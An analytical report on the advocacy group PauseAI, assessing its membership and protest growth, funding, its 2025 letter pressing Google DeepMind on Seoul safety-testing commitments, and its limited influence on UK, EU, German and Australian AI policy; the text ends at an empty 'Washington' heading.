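# PauseAI's track record and its influence on AI policy and public debate

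## What PauseAI wants and how far it has grown

PauseAI is a volunteer-based campaign that asks governments to halt the training of more powerful general-purpose AI systems until developers can make them safe. Joep Meindertsma, an entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, in May 2023. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, had published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. Meindertsma, who had worried about the risks of AI since reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, put his job as head of a software firm on hold and opened an online chat server for people willing to campaign. Their first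 protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels in May 2023, drew a handful of people.

The call for a pause was famous before PauseAI existed. Meindertsma set up a permanent organisation to keep making it, and made the demand more ambitious. The letter had asked for a six-month pause, whereas PauseAI wants one that lasts until the systems are safe, under an international treaty run by an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Developers could train a general AI system only if they could guarantee its safety, and could release it only if it had no dangerous capabilities.

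Joseph Miller, who directs the British chapter, described the agency in more detail in *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026). It would decide when developers may safely build more powerful systems, and any sufficiently large group of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman one. The veto is meant to give countries bargaining power. Those that feared missing out on the benefits could hold out for a share, and democracies could block a deployment that an authoritarian state meant to turn on its own people. Miller thinks states could enforce all this because the supply chain for AI chips runs through so few places. Once researchers know how to make superhuman AI safe, the agency would control any such system before its release and could use it to police the treaty. This arrangement would require a good deal more of governments than a halt to training. PauseAI generally defers to other groups,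 such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on treaty texts and enforcement details.

### Why politicians who agree do nothing

*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a mid-2026 fundraising post by Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, gives the fullest account of how volunteers could bring about a treaty. Fournes runs PauseAI Global, the central body, and Miller names da Rui as his deputy in Britain. They begin with an imaginary member of the European Parliament who sits through an excellent briefing on AI risk, more or less believes it, and does nothing. Acting would mean fighting an industry her own government is courting, she might look foolish if the worry came to nothing, and none of her voters has written to her about it. Da Rui and Fournes argue that a better briefing would change none of this, but that after six months of steady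 letters from constituents who will remember the issue at the next election, she could agree without taking such a political risk.

The two authors list five conditions for a pause: a visible public mandate, agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible course, enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive, a technical framework ready to use, and people able to turn a sudden crisis into political action. PauseAI works on the first, third and fifth and leaves the rest mainly to experts and policy groups. The authors are in a hurry because of the fifth condition. They expect some shock to set off a brief surge of public involvement, and think only a movement that already exists can make use of it.

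PauseAI treats the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe, and writes that it would back a better method if one appeared. It keeps its public demand simple because a crowd cannot rally behind a hedged list of policy options.

Da Rui and Fournes give only one real example of a reluctant politician. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at their Brussels conference in February 2026 and asked for more public support. This is thin evidence, because the account is PauseAI's own and a politician who tells campaigners to come back with more people may just be declining politely. Da Rui and Fournes also concede that governments reached earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency behind them. They answer that companies and states have far stronger reasons to press on with AI, so only organised voters can offset them. That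 is plausible, but it means the movement would need to be very large, and PauseAI started from almost nothing.

### Two organisations with one name

PauseAI registered as a non-profit foundation, PauseAI Global, in February 2024. For PauseAI's first two and a half years, around twenty people shared the leadership, and different subsets of them attended each meeting. In December 2025 a small paid executive team took over. Fournes became chief executive after about ten years working in deep learning and two unpaid years spent mostly building PauseAI France. Meindertsma moved to the board, which oversees Fournes.

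The new team also turned the network into a federation. Each national chapter adopts the same core values, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct, and uses the PauseAI name under a licence that the central organisation can revoke. Chapters make almost all other decisions themselves and increasingly have to raise their own money. The licence exists to stop the movement drifting into general hostility to AI, which is a real risk. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting under the post by da Rui and Fournes, guessed that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances.

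PauseAI US is outside the federation. Miller describes it as fully independent, collaborating only informally with the other chapters. It wants the same global treaty but also pursues federal and state safeguards. In *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders*, it sought volunteers to run local groups for five to ten hours a week each. The organisation, a tax-exempt charity, calls its team small. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, an appeal for donations for 2026, it projected a yearly budget of $440,000, in line with the year before. Da Rui and Fournes put PauseAI's total spending outside the United States since 2023 at under $600,000, so the American group planned to spend in one year nearly three quarters of what the rest had spent in three years.

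### Members, volunteers and sign-ups

Around its second anniversary, PauseAI reported over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries. By mid-2026, according to da Rui and Fournes, the federation had more than 15 national groups and around 200 people a month were applying to volunteer.

Applicants do not necessarily become volunteers, and the two authors admit that newcomers arrive faster than the federation can take them in. They also mention that PauseAI could not track participation in its campaigns until it introduced Activoice, a tool for emailing representatives in under a minute. Their reference to "thousands of supporters and volunteers" therefore deserves some caution, at least for the earlier years.

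PauseAI's most reliable membership figure is from France, where it has more than a hundred paying members. PauseAI France employs its own staff and started ten local groups between December 2025 and mid-2026. Da Rui and Fournes call it the first chapter to support itself.

The largest and the most candid counts of PauseAI's supporters both come from Britain. After a fortnight of alarming news about AI in September 2026, Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reported that "tens of thousands" of people had signed up to the British campaign within days. Foot gives no source for the figure, though he interviewed Miller for the article. A few months earlier, in a reply to a reader under *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller had counted about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably come to an event when asked.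 Even allowing for some growth over the summer, the people who had signed up by September probably outnumbered regular volunteers by hundreds to one.

Miller's plans depend on the workers. In one of his two scenarios for success, 10,000 highly dedicated volunteers lobby Parliament the way the sugar industry lobbies in the United States, with 20 in every constituency ready to request a meeting with their MP. For this scenario he loosened his definition of such a volunteer to someone who gives five hours a month, including time at events. Growing from 20 people to 10,000 takes about nine doublings. He put the chance of reaching that number before AI transforms society at roughly 20 per cent with the staff he had, and around 50 per cent with ten staff.

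Attendance at PauseAI's training conferences gives a rough idea of how many committed volunteers it has across countries, since people have to travel and give up a weekend. Around 60 volunteers came to the London conference in June 2025, and about 80 people from fifteen countries came to the Brussels one in February 2026. Attendance therefore grew by about a third in eight months, much more slowly than at the marches, though it also depends on how large a conference the organisers can afford.

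### Protest attendance

Miller told Foot that the first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, consisted of himself and its organiser, Alistair Stewart. That October, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* advertised demonstrations in seven places across six countries. By May 2024 PauseAI was protesting in thirteen countries on one day. The protests spread to new countries much faster than they grew in size. When Miller began spending most of his time on the British chapter, in about spring 2025, its largest protest had still drawn fewer than 50 people.

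On 28 February 2026 a far bigger crowd marched past AI companies' offices in the King's Cross area of London. PauseAI organised the march with several other groups, mainly Pull the Plug, a new organisation focused on the harms of existing AI products. PauseAI (2026) gave the lowest estimate of attendance, more than 300, in a press release that day, and its later posts repeat 300. Pull the Plug estimated 500, and a volunteer who marched recalled "thousands" in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026). Miller calls his own figure of 300 highly uncertain because nobody could see the whole crowd at once, and because his counts reflect the largest number present at one time and miss people who came and went.

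PauseAI marched in London again on 21 November 2026, from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports a turnout of around 1,000 for what PauseAI described as its largest rally so far. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, reports "hundreds". Both figures could be roughly right if the crowd fell somewhat short of a thousand.

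Two weeks later, the Swedish chapter nearly matched London's turnout. Johansson (2026), in *Hundratals demonstrerade för en AI-paus*, reported up to 800 demonstrators in Stockholm on 5 December, while Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026), an AI-written summary of other outlets' coverage, puts the number at several hundred. This may be the more interesting result, because the group's big crowds had always been in London. The demonstration was still small by Stockholm's standards. About 50,000 people had joined a climate march there in August, according to Sweden Herald's *50,000 Join Climate March in Stockholm in Record Show of Support* (2026).

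### Does attendance double every seven months?

Miller wrote in the first half of 2026 that British protests had grown "(very) roughly" exponentially, with attendance doubling about every seven months. A commenter under *One year of PauseAI UK* doubted this, pointing out that turnout was flat between November 2023 and May 2024, dipped in February 2025, and reached about 75 in June 2025. Turnout jumped to 300 in February 2026, but that march combined two movements. Miller said PauseAI and Pull the Plug had supplied equal numbers of marchers, which would mean about 150 people came for a pause.

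Miller granted most of this. He thought 150 was a bit low, because many people had come for both groups, but wrote that he had not meant anyone to take seven months seriously as a specific number. He still held that the protests were growing and that the growth was speeding up. Sign-ups through PauseAI's own page are better evidence for him, because they leave out most of the Pull the Plug crowd. By the commenter's figures, they rose from a little over 100 in June 2025 to 227 in February 2026, a doubling in seven or eight months, though this is based on only two data points.

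The November march offers a test that neither of them had. If turnout doubled every seven months from 300 in February, the crowd would be about 700 by 21 November. A turnout of 1,000 would exceed that and meet Miller's target of a protest at least twice the size of February's. But the implied growth rate depends heavily on which counts are used. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that Anadolu's "hundreds" means 600.

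| Count used for February 2026 | Doubling time if 1,000 came in November | Doubling time if 600 came |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (Pull the Plug's estimate) | about 9 months | about 33 months |
| 300 (PauseAI's figure) | about 5 months | about 9 months |
| 150 (the commenter's estimate of pause supporters) | about 3 months | about 4 months |

Every figure in the table shows growth, but little else is certain. The September surge came between the two marches, so the increase may reflect one unusual fortnight more than a steady trend. After tens of thousands of people signed up, at most 1,000 marched, which suggests that no more than about one in twenty of the new supporters came, though many of them must live a long way from London.

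Miller's second scenario for success ends with a million people marching on Westminster and a prime minister who feels obliged to open negotiations for a pause. Even if the seven-month doubling time is right, going from 1,000 to a million would take ten doublings, or nearly six years. That would put the march in September 2032, well after many people in the movement expect superhuman AI.

In the scenario, the crowds suddenly become enormous after a serious but survivable AI catastrophe, rather than through steady doubling. The commenter reckoned that the trend alone would yield about 10,000 marchers by early 2029, so the catastrophe would have to multiply turnout a hundredfold. He gave the trend a 50 per cent chance of holding, such a catastrophe 10 per cent, and a real government response another 10 per cent, for a combined chance of 0.5 per cent. Miller objected that the last two are far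 from independent, because a government is much more likely to act after a disaster, and he put the chance of the disaster itself nearer 30 per cent. The objection about independence is a good one, but it also makes the scenario depend mostly on an event that PauseAI does not control, rather than on PauseAI's growth rate.

### Money

Miller attributed the poor turnout in February 2025 to being busy and putting far less work into organising than usual. He wrote that attendance is always strongly correlated with that work. This is modest evidence that PauseAI's efforts affect the size of protests, beyond the effect of the news. It also means that growth depends on somebody paying the organisers.

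The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter, was for a while one of PauseAI's funders, and its 2025 grant let PauseAI advertise four paid positions. By mid-2026 money was short. PauseAI UK cost about £100,000 a year, all of it from PauseAI Global, which could fund it only until the end of June. Less than a month before that deadline, Miller told a reader that his appeal had raised about £5,000. Da Rui and Fournes said Global's own funds would last until October 2026, and they wanted $300,000 a year just to keep the executive team and its conferences going. About $1 million a year would pay for the growth they had planned, including new chapters in Asia, where PauseAI had no organised presence. With $3.5 million they would hire senior lobbying staff in places such as Britain and the EU and run paid advertising campaigns.

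Both dates passed and the campaign continued, with marches in London in November and Stockholm in December. The funding shortage seems to have continued too. On 25 November, in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) described grassroots groups as "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the AI safety field and argued that more money would be useful within weeks. Gates founded a grassroots group and is not a neutral source. Volunteers can organise a march without a paid head office, so the marches don't show whether PauseAI Global raised its $300,000.

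## The Google DeepMind letter and pressure on AI companies

The clearest sign that PauseAI has affected an AI company comes from its 2025 campaign against Google DeepMind, the London laboratory behind Google's Gemini models. PauseAI accused Google of breaking promises about safety testing and asked the company to keep them, rather than asking DeepMind to pause. Politicians could support this modest demand more easily, and the campaign's effect is easier to judge because Google had made the promises in public.

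### What Google promised in Seoul

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments held an AI summit in Seoul. On its first day 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), highlighted their promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risks below thresholds set in advance.

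The later dispute was about paragraphs I and VIII of the commitments, which are archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under paragraph I, companies assess a model's risks before deploying it and consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". Under paragraph VIII, they explain "how, if at all," outside bodies such as governments help to assess those risks.

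These promises are voluntary and loose. Under "as appropriate", a company can decide when outside testing is worthwhile, and under "if at all", it can involve no government as long as it says so. The text also refers to companies' "home governments", meaning those of the countries where they are headquartered, which for Google is the United States. So Google had promised to explain what part, if any, governments played, but had never promised to show its models to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, before release.

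### The missing safety report

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat rival systems "by meaningful margins", but published nothing about its safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that Google would publish a report at the full launch. TIME later pointed out that, days before Doshi's statement, Google had opened the model to everyone on its free service, which hundreds of millions of people use.

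In April, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that *Fortune* had asked Google whether AISI or its American counterpart had evaluated the model. A spokesperson described internal testing but did not answer the question. A week later, 22 days after the release, Google published a model card, a document summarising what a model can do and how its developer tested it, with a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added 17 pages of detail, concluding that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous gains in areas such as hacking. Google now mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

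PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argued that Google had broken the spirit of paragraph I and had "explicitly violated" paragraph VIII. The second charge is much stronger. Google could defend its timing by arguing about when an experimental model counts as deployed, but reporters had asked it for exactly the information paragraph VIII covers and it had not provided it. Google's best defence on paragraph VIII is probably that the paragraph sets no deadline.

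Google was not unusually secretive for an AI company. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and by late August Elon Musk's xAI had not published one for Grok 4, released in July. Miller told TIME that the group chose Google because DeepMind was close by.

### The protest and the letter

On 30 June 2025 PauseAI held what was then its largest protest, outside DeepMind's office in King's Cross. Loubser, in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, a report for the local paper, described a mock trial of the company on its own doorstep. One protester had flown in from Philadelphia and warned her that AI would kill "you and your kids". The formal demands were much milder. On PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), a page for the event, the organisers called a moratorium their ultimate goal but asked Google for only three things:

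- to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
- to publish a timeline for safety reports on all future models
- to state, for each release, which governments and outside testers took part and when

PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), sent on 29 August, made the same three demands of DeepMind's chief executive. *TIME* and *Fortune* both reported 60 signatories, while PauseAI UK's page lists 63. Of those 63, only 14 are members of the House of Commons, while 20 are peers, two are bishops, and 27 sit in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories came from more than ten parties and included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a peer who campaigns on digital rights.

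PauseAI volunteers had emailed their MPs asking them to sign, so the letter was also a small test of whether constituents can influence politicians. Fourteen of the 650 MPs signed, which is a modest result. The peers and bishops who signed have no constituents, so they presumably had other reasons.

Google said it was keeping its commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Google's models undergo checks "including by U.K. AISI" as part of their development, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after releasing it, though most readers would take the spokesperson's statement to mean that AISI had tested the model before its release. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis to TIME as being among its other outside testers.

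This disclosure is PauseAI's firmest result against a company. Earlier attempts to get information had produced very little. *Fortune* had asked Google in April. In June and July, the government received written parliamentary questions about Google's compliance, which appear in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). Both times the minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the government expected companies to stand by their agreements and that AISI was in discussions with all the major developers. She did not say whether Google had broken its agreement. About a month before the letter, a member of the House of Lords also complained about the missing report, but the reply was mainly about AISI's good work, according to a transcript on Westminster Brief.

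It seems fair to credit PauseAI UK's campaign with most of the disclosure, and with the embarrassment to Google when a former defence secretary accused it of treating its commitments as optional. PauseAI UK gave TIME the letter before publication, with 60 politicians' names attached, and so provided a reason to return to an old story. The model was five months old by August, however, so Google had less to lose by answering, and a persistent reporter might have got the same facts without the letter.

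### Did Google change how it tests Gemini?

Google launched its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025), 81 days after the letter. According to PauseAI UK's account of its achievements, AISI had access to the model before deployment. Miller mentions the letter and AISI's access together and does not quite claim that one caused the other, although a reader could easily infer it.

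| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Safety report | 22 days after release | With the release |
| AISI's access | After release | "Early access", according to Google |
| Other outside testers | Named five months later, to TIME | Named in the launch post |
| Dates of outside tests | Not in the model card | Not in the launch post |

In Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Google wrote that it had "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI". This suggests that AISI had the model before the public did, but neither Google nor the government has said how long before. In January 2026 the government was asked in a parliamentary question, which took AISI's access to Gemini 3 for granted, whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same access (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the minister, replied that the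 government gives no "running commentary" on which models it tests. A proper answer would have provided a useful comparison, because the letter would look less important if companies that PauseAI had left alone were sharing their models in the same way.

It is also unclear whether early access was new for Google. Nolan and Kahn reported that Google had given AISI earlier generations of Gemini, but did not say whether it did so before their release. DeepMind says in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) that it has worked with AISI since November 2023 to test its most capable models. AISI had already run several pre-deployment tests by February 2025. If some of those involved Gemini, then Google lapsed with Gemini 2.5 Pro and returned to its earlier practice with Gemini 3 Pro. The letter could still have hastened that return, but this would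 be a smaller achievement than winning access for the first time.

Google had other reasons to be generous to AISI that autumn. On 11 December, about three weeks after the launch, the UK government published its *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), a non-binding three-year agreement that Hassabis signed himself. It promises AISI "priority technical access" to DeepMind's frontier models, and also covers a possible "Gemini for Government" service and AI tools for British scientists. Officials and DeepMind were probably discussing it while Google prepared Gemini 3 for release. A company hoping to work across the public sector has good reason to cooperate with the government's testers, with or without pressure from campaigners. The government's spokesperson gave a different explanation in a parliamentary exchange in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*,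 saying that AISI gets early access because developers respect it.

The letter asked Google for prompt and specific disclosure, not for AISI to test models before release, and the changes in Google's disclosure match the letter's demands more closely. Google again called its new model a preview, but this time it did not use the label to delay the safety report. A writer on thezvi, a newsletter about AI, credited the company with publishing a model card and safety results at launch but complained that the results still did not name the outside testers, though Google had named some of them in its launch post. That month Google also published a separate assessment of severe risks, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). If the letter changed anything at Google, it more likely led to faster reporting than to AISI's access, so PauseAI UK may have chosen the weaker example to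 advertise.

Even here, the press also has a strong claim to the credit. According to PauseAI's own protest page, Google published its first model card "under pressure" in April, two months before PauseAI protested outside the building. Journalists had embarrassed Google over the late report long before politicians did. Soon after the letter, the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi also went on hunger strike outside DeepMind to urge its staff to do everything they could to stop the race to build more powerful AI.

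The dates on which AISI received each Gemini model would do much to show whether the letter changed Google's practice. If Google had arranged the Gemini 3 tests before 29 August, the letter cannot have caused them. PauseAI's case would be much stronger if AISI had never seen a Gemini model before release until that autumn, and stronger still if someone at Google or AISI remembered the letter coming up in a decision. Google's launch post, its partnership announcement and the memorandum all leave the letter out, but this is weak evidence against PauseAI because companies seldom credit their critics. Based on the public evidence, the letter may have helped to change Google's practice, but the earlier press coverage and the government's dealings with the company could explain the change without it.

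### The King's Cross march and talk of slowing down

The February 2026 march went past the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI used it to ask the heads of AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause, a larger request than it had made in the letter. PauseAI UK says *MIT Technology Review*, *The Independent* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered the event.

The protest combined PauseAI's message with Pull the Plug's concern about present harms. AI Productivity's *Hundreds March Through London's AI Tech Hub in Organized Anti-AI Protest* recorded placards reading "EXTINCTION=BAD" and "Demis the Menace". In Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Fournes tells the crowd outside DeepMind that its members disagree about a great deal but have all reached the same conclusion: "slow down". That demand is vaguer than a call for an international treaty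 to halt training, and a company could claim to meet it by delaying a single product. The coalition drew a bigger crowd but made the demand somewhat less clear.

PauseAI asked for a public statement because it does not expect any company to stop alone. Da Rui and Fournes think some company leaders believe the race is inevitable and stay in it for fear that the outcome would be worse without them. Da Rui and Fournes agree that a unilateral pause is not a long-term solution, but they hope to persuade these leaders that cooperation is possible, so that they will sign up when their competitors do. They consider other leaders reckless and think only a treaty will bind them. A chief executive in the first group could endorse a pause and keep building in the meantime, so the endorsement would require little sacrifice. It could still be useful, because a government would find it harder to dismiss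 a pause as unrealistic if the companies had said they would accept one.

Anthropic said in 2026 that having the option to slow or pause AI development would be good for the world, but this falls short of asking governments to use that option. The statement is also hard to attribute to protesters. Anthropic was not one of the three companies on the march's route, and it already described itself as "a safety-focused organization" when it signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. All 16 companies that signed accepted then that they might have to stop in extreme circumstances, so a conditional willingness to halt was part of the industry's official position nearly two years before the march. It would be stronger evidence of the protesters' influence if a company leader moved from that position to supporting a treaty and gave public pressure as a reason.

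Google kept releasing more powerful models after the 2025 letter. It put Gemini 3 into its search engine on launch day, a first for a new Gemini model, and promised more models in the series soon. But it held back Gemini 3's most powerful reasoning mode, Deep Think, for a few extra weeks of safety testing.

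## Summits, parliaments and legislation

PauseAI wants a treaty, which only governments can sign, so it aims most of its campaigning at politicians. As far as the public record shows, no law, treaty or summit declaration yet owes its existence or wording to PauseAI. Its volunteers have had more success with individual politicians, some of whom have thanked the group in Parliament or signed statements at its request. But those politicians have mostly asked their governments for something milder than a pause.

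### Four summits

Governments have held four international AI summits since 2023, and PauseAI has campaigned around each of them.

| Summit | PauseAI's request | PauseAI's action | Official result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A pause under a binding treaty | Protests advertised in six countries beforehand, and one at the summit | A declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm |
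| Seoul, May 2024 | An end to the race | Protests in thirteen countries on one day | Voluntary safety commitments from 16 companies |
| Paris, February 2025 | Firm safety commitments | Protests, including one in Melbourne | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which Britain and the United States did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Mandatory testing and enforceable international rules | A petition, and emails to politicians in up to fourteen countries | A programme about spreading AI's benefits |

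The Seoul summit came closest to a pause, because companies there made a conditional promise to halt. PauseAI's protests probably had little influence on that promise, since they took place about a week before the announcement, when the companies and governments must already have settled most of the text.

Meindertsma called the Bletchley declaration a small first step and asked for binding treaties like the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. The summits then moved away from safety. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the New Delhi summit as "a decisive shift" from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits. Vikaspedia's *AI Responsibility Campaign* lists the summit's seven themes as human capital, inclusion, trust, resilience, science, resources and social good. Only trust and perhaps resilience are close to PauseAI's concerns.

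PauseAI had softened its request by the 2026 summit in New Delhi. In 2024 Meindertsma said the people going to Seoul were the only ones with the power to stop the race. *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, PauseAI's campaign page for New Delhi, lists demands for independent safety tests before release, international oversight with real enforcement powers, and binding commitments, but not for a pause.

Da Rui and Fournes report that twelve chapters took part, that supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries, and that thousands of people signed the petition. The country count may be slightly high, since the campaign page lists fourteen but marks Germany's email tool as unfinished. The petition reached 1,000 signatures four days before the summit, according to PauseAI Global's *1.000+ signatures and counting! Help increase momentum for the final week!* (2026). The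 closed Australian version shows the number 6,796, presumably the total for all countries, because PauseAI Australia reports only 70 signatures and 70 emails of its own.

PauseAI had promised to publish how many people took part and how many policymakers they contacted, but da Rui and Fournes give only "thousands". They call the campaign a successful test of the federation's infrastructure and do not claim that it changed the summit. The Australian chapter said that Australia had gone to New Delhi, ignored the risks and talked about dividing the gains.

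### The Westminster Hall debate

On 10 December 2025, MPs debated AI safety for 90 minutes in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where they can discuss issues but not vote. In the official record on Parallel Parliament (2025), Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the debate, thanks Miller and Jonathan Bostock of PauseAI, along with two other people, for "their help in preparing for this debate", and urges all MPs to read PauseAI's briefing.

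PauseAI UK was certainly involved in the debate, but Mohamed did not say who proposed it or who wrote the speeches. In its appeal to donors, PauseAI UK says that it proposed the debate and drafted some of the speeches. In evidence in January 2026 to Parliament, which was best placed to check, it said only that it had "assisted in the organisation" of the debate. Both statements could be true.

Mohamed asked for an AI bill and perhaps a new select committee. Shockat Adam, another independent, said the question about AI was "not whether to halt its progression" but how to make it safe. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, wanted mandatory testing of frontier models and doubted that companies were keeping to international agreements, a complaint PauseAI UK also made in its letter to Google DeepMind. Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru came closest to PauseAI's position. He called for a global ban on superintelligence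 until it could be understood and controlled, and asked Britain to bring the AI powers together to discuss it. He also thought recent summits had put growth ahead of safety. Much of the rest of the debate was about chatbots, deepfakes and novelists' copyright.

Neither of the two largest parties took up Lake's idea. Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, thought it "naive at best" to expect hostile states to observe international rules on AI. Narayan, the minister, said regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, and he would not commit to a bill.

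MPs had their own reasons to press for a debate, since Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules for the most powerful models. Still, Mohamed's thanks make it likely that PauseAI UK did much to bring about this particular debate, and that it raised the risk of extinction with MPs who might otherwise have talked only about chatbots. The debate did not change the government's position.

### The cyber security bill

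PauseAI UK next turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which requires providers of essential services to report more cyber incidents. The bill was already going through Parliament, so campaigners did not have to persuade ministers to introduce a new one.

Under the bill, an incident's significance depends on how much it disrupts, how many people it affects, how long it lasts and how wide an area it covers. In written evidence, PauseAI UK (2026) argued that these criteria would miss an AI system that failed in a small but entirely new way, so nobody would recognise the pattern and the same fault could recur in a more dangerous place. It wanted new kinds of AI failure to count towards an incident's significance, and wanted the national cyber response team to send technical details to AISI within 72 hours. It also asked ministers to report on the law every two years instead of every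 five. It considered the most important gap to be that operators would have no duty to ensure they could switch off a compromised AI system and carry on without it.

These ideas reached at least one parliamentarian, who asked in a written question on 18 March 2026, listed on Parallel Parliament, whether the bill's reporting criteria would capture "novel failure modes arising from autonomous or adaptive machine learning systems". That is almost word for word the first concern in PauseAI UK's summary. Narayan replied that operators would have to report any incident that met the threshold, regardless of its cause. This hardly answered the objection that the threshold itself was wrong.

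The Commons debated the bill's remaining stages on 16 June (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). A month later, parliamentarians were still complaining of an "AI-shaped hole in it" (Howse, 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*). The bill evidently still lacked PauseAI UK's main proposals. In the Lords, Beeban Kidron, who had signed the DeepMind letter, tabled an amendment to find out whether the bill covered chatbots at all (UK Parliament, 2026, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*).

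On 19 October, the UK government tabled an amendment meant to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says a clause, probably the same one, would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. The amendment's purpose resembles that of PauseAI UK's January proposal, but its powers go well beyond anything PauseAI UK had asked for.

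The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because by October ministers had a more immediate reason to act. A week earlier, Narayan (2026) had announced in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that he would look again at the bill, and he pointed to AI agents that could increasingly act on their own. PauseAI UK seems to have been early with the idea, but nothing links its evidence to the government's text.

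In the first half of 2026, PauseAI UK also began campaigning for an AI liability bill, which would make developers liable for harm their systems help cause. Miller thought it was the most useful law Britain could realistically pass soon, and was building a coalition of organisations to support it. The government did not seem close to agreeing. In a June debate on Westminster Brief, a member of the Lords said ministers were legislating on cybersecurity but had "hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety".

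### Brussels, Berlin and Canberra

PauseAI's February 2026 training weekend in Brussels ended with a public conference inside the European Parliament, co-hosted by Ondřej Kolář, a Czech member. Stuart Russell gave the keynote, and the other speakers included Brando Benifei and Victor Negrescu, a vice-president of the Parliament. The panellists came from four political families. Eight members attended, about one per cent of the Parliament, along with aides and journalists. If the eight include Kolář, Benifei and Negrescu, five members came just to listen. Bricmont's request for more public support, on which da Rui and Fournes base much of their case, therefore came from someone within a small and probably sympathetic group.

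Benifei's contribution could matter more, because he was one of the two members who led the Parliament's work on the EU's AI Act. PauseAI has given two different accounts of what he said about the code of practice, a voluntary document that helps developers of general-purpose AI comply with the Act. Da Rui and Fournes write that the conference "led" Benifei to suggest extending the code towards conditional restrictions on developing AI beyond certain capability thresholds. According to Miller, Benifei argued that the code could cover models that companies use internally.

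The first proposal would amount to a conditional pause, while the second would regulate what a company does with a model it has already built. Benifei may have made both points. Miller's account is safer to rely on because it is more limited and does not depend on an experienced legislator having changed his mind at a single conference. Miller hoped to work with Benifei on such changes, so the changes were still only an idea in the first half of 2026.

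PauseAI's German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, about one in sixteen. It also wrote a public statement asking the government to support red lines for AI, limits that developers must not cross, and 152 professors signed it. Several national radio stations and a *Die Zeit* newsletter mentioned it. Red lines are easier to endorse than a pause, because signatories can support them while disagreeing about where they should be. Da Rui and Fournes do not name any German policy that changed as a result.

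PauseAI Australia can show a more direct effect on individual politicians. One of its volunteers publicly asked Senator Pocock to sign the Future of Life Institute's statement against developing superintelligence, and he agreed. The chapter says its emails and a question at a public meeting prompted five politicians to sign. Its petition to the Australian Parliament for mandatory safety tests and a treaty to pause frontier AI received 168 signatures and a formal reply from the minister.

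The chapter also lists the Australian AI Safety Institute, announced in late 2025, as one of its three main policy goals achieved. It doesn't claim to have caused the decision, and Britain had set up a similar institute two years earlier, so Australia had an obvious model to follow.

### Washington

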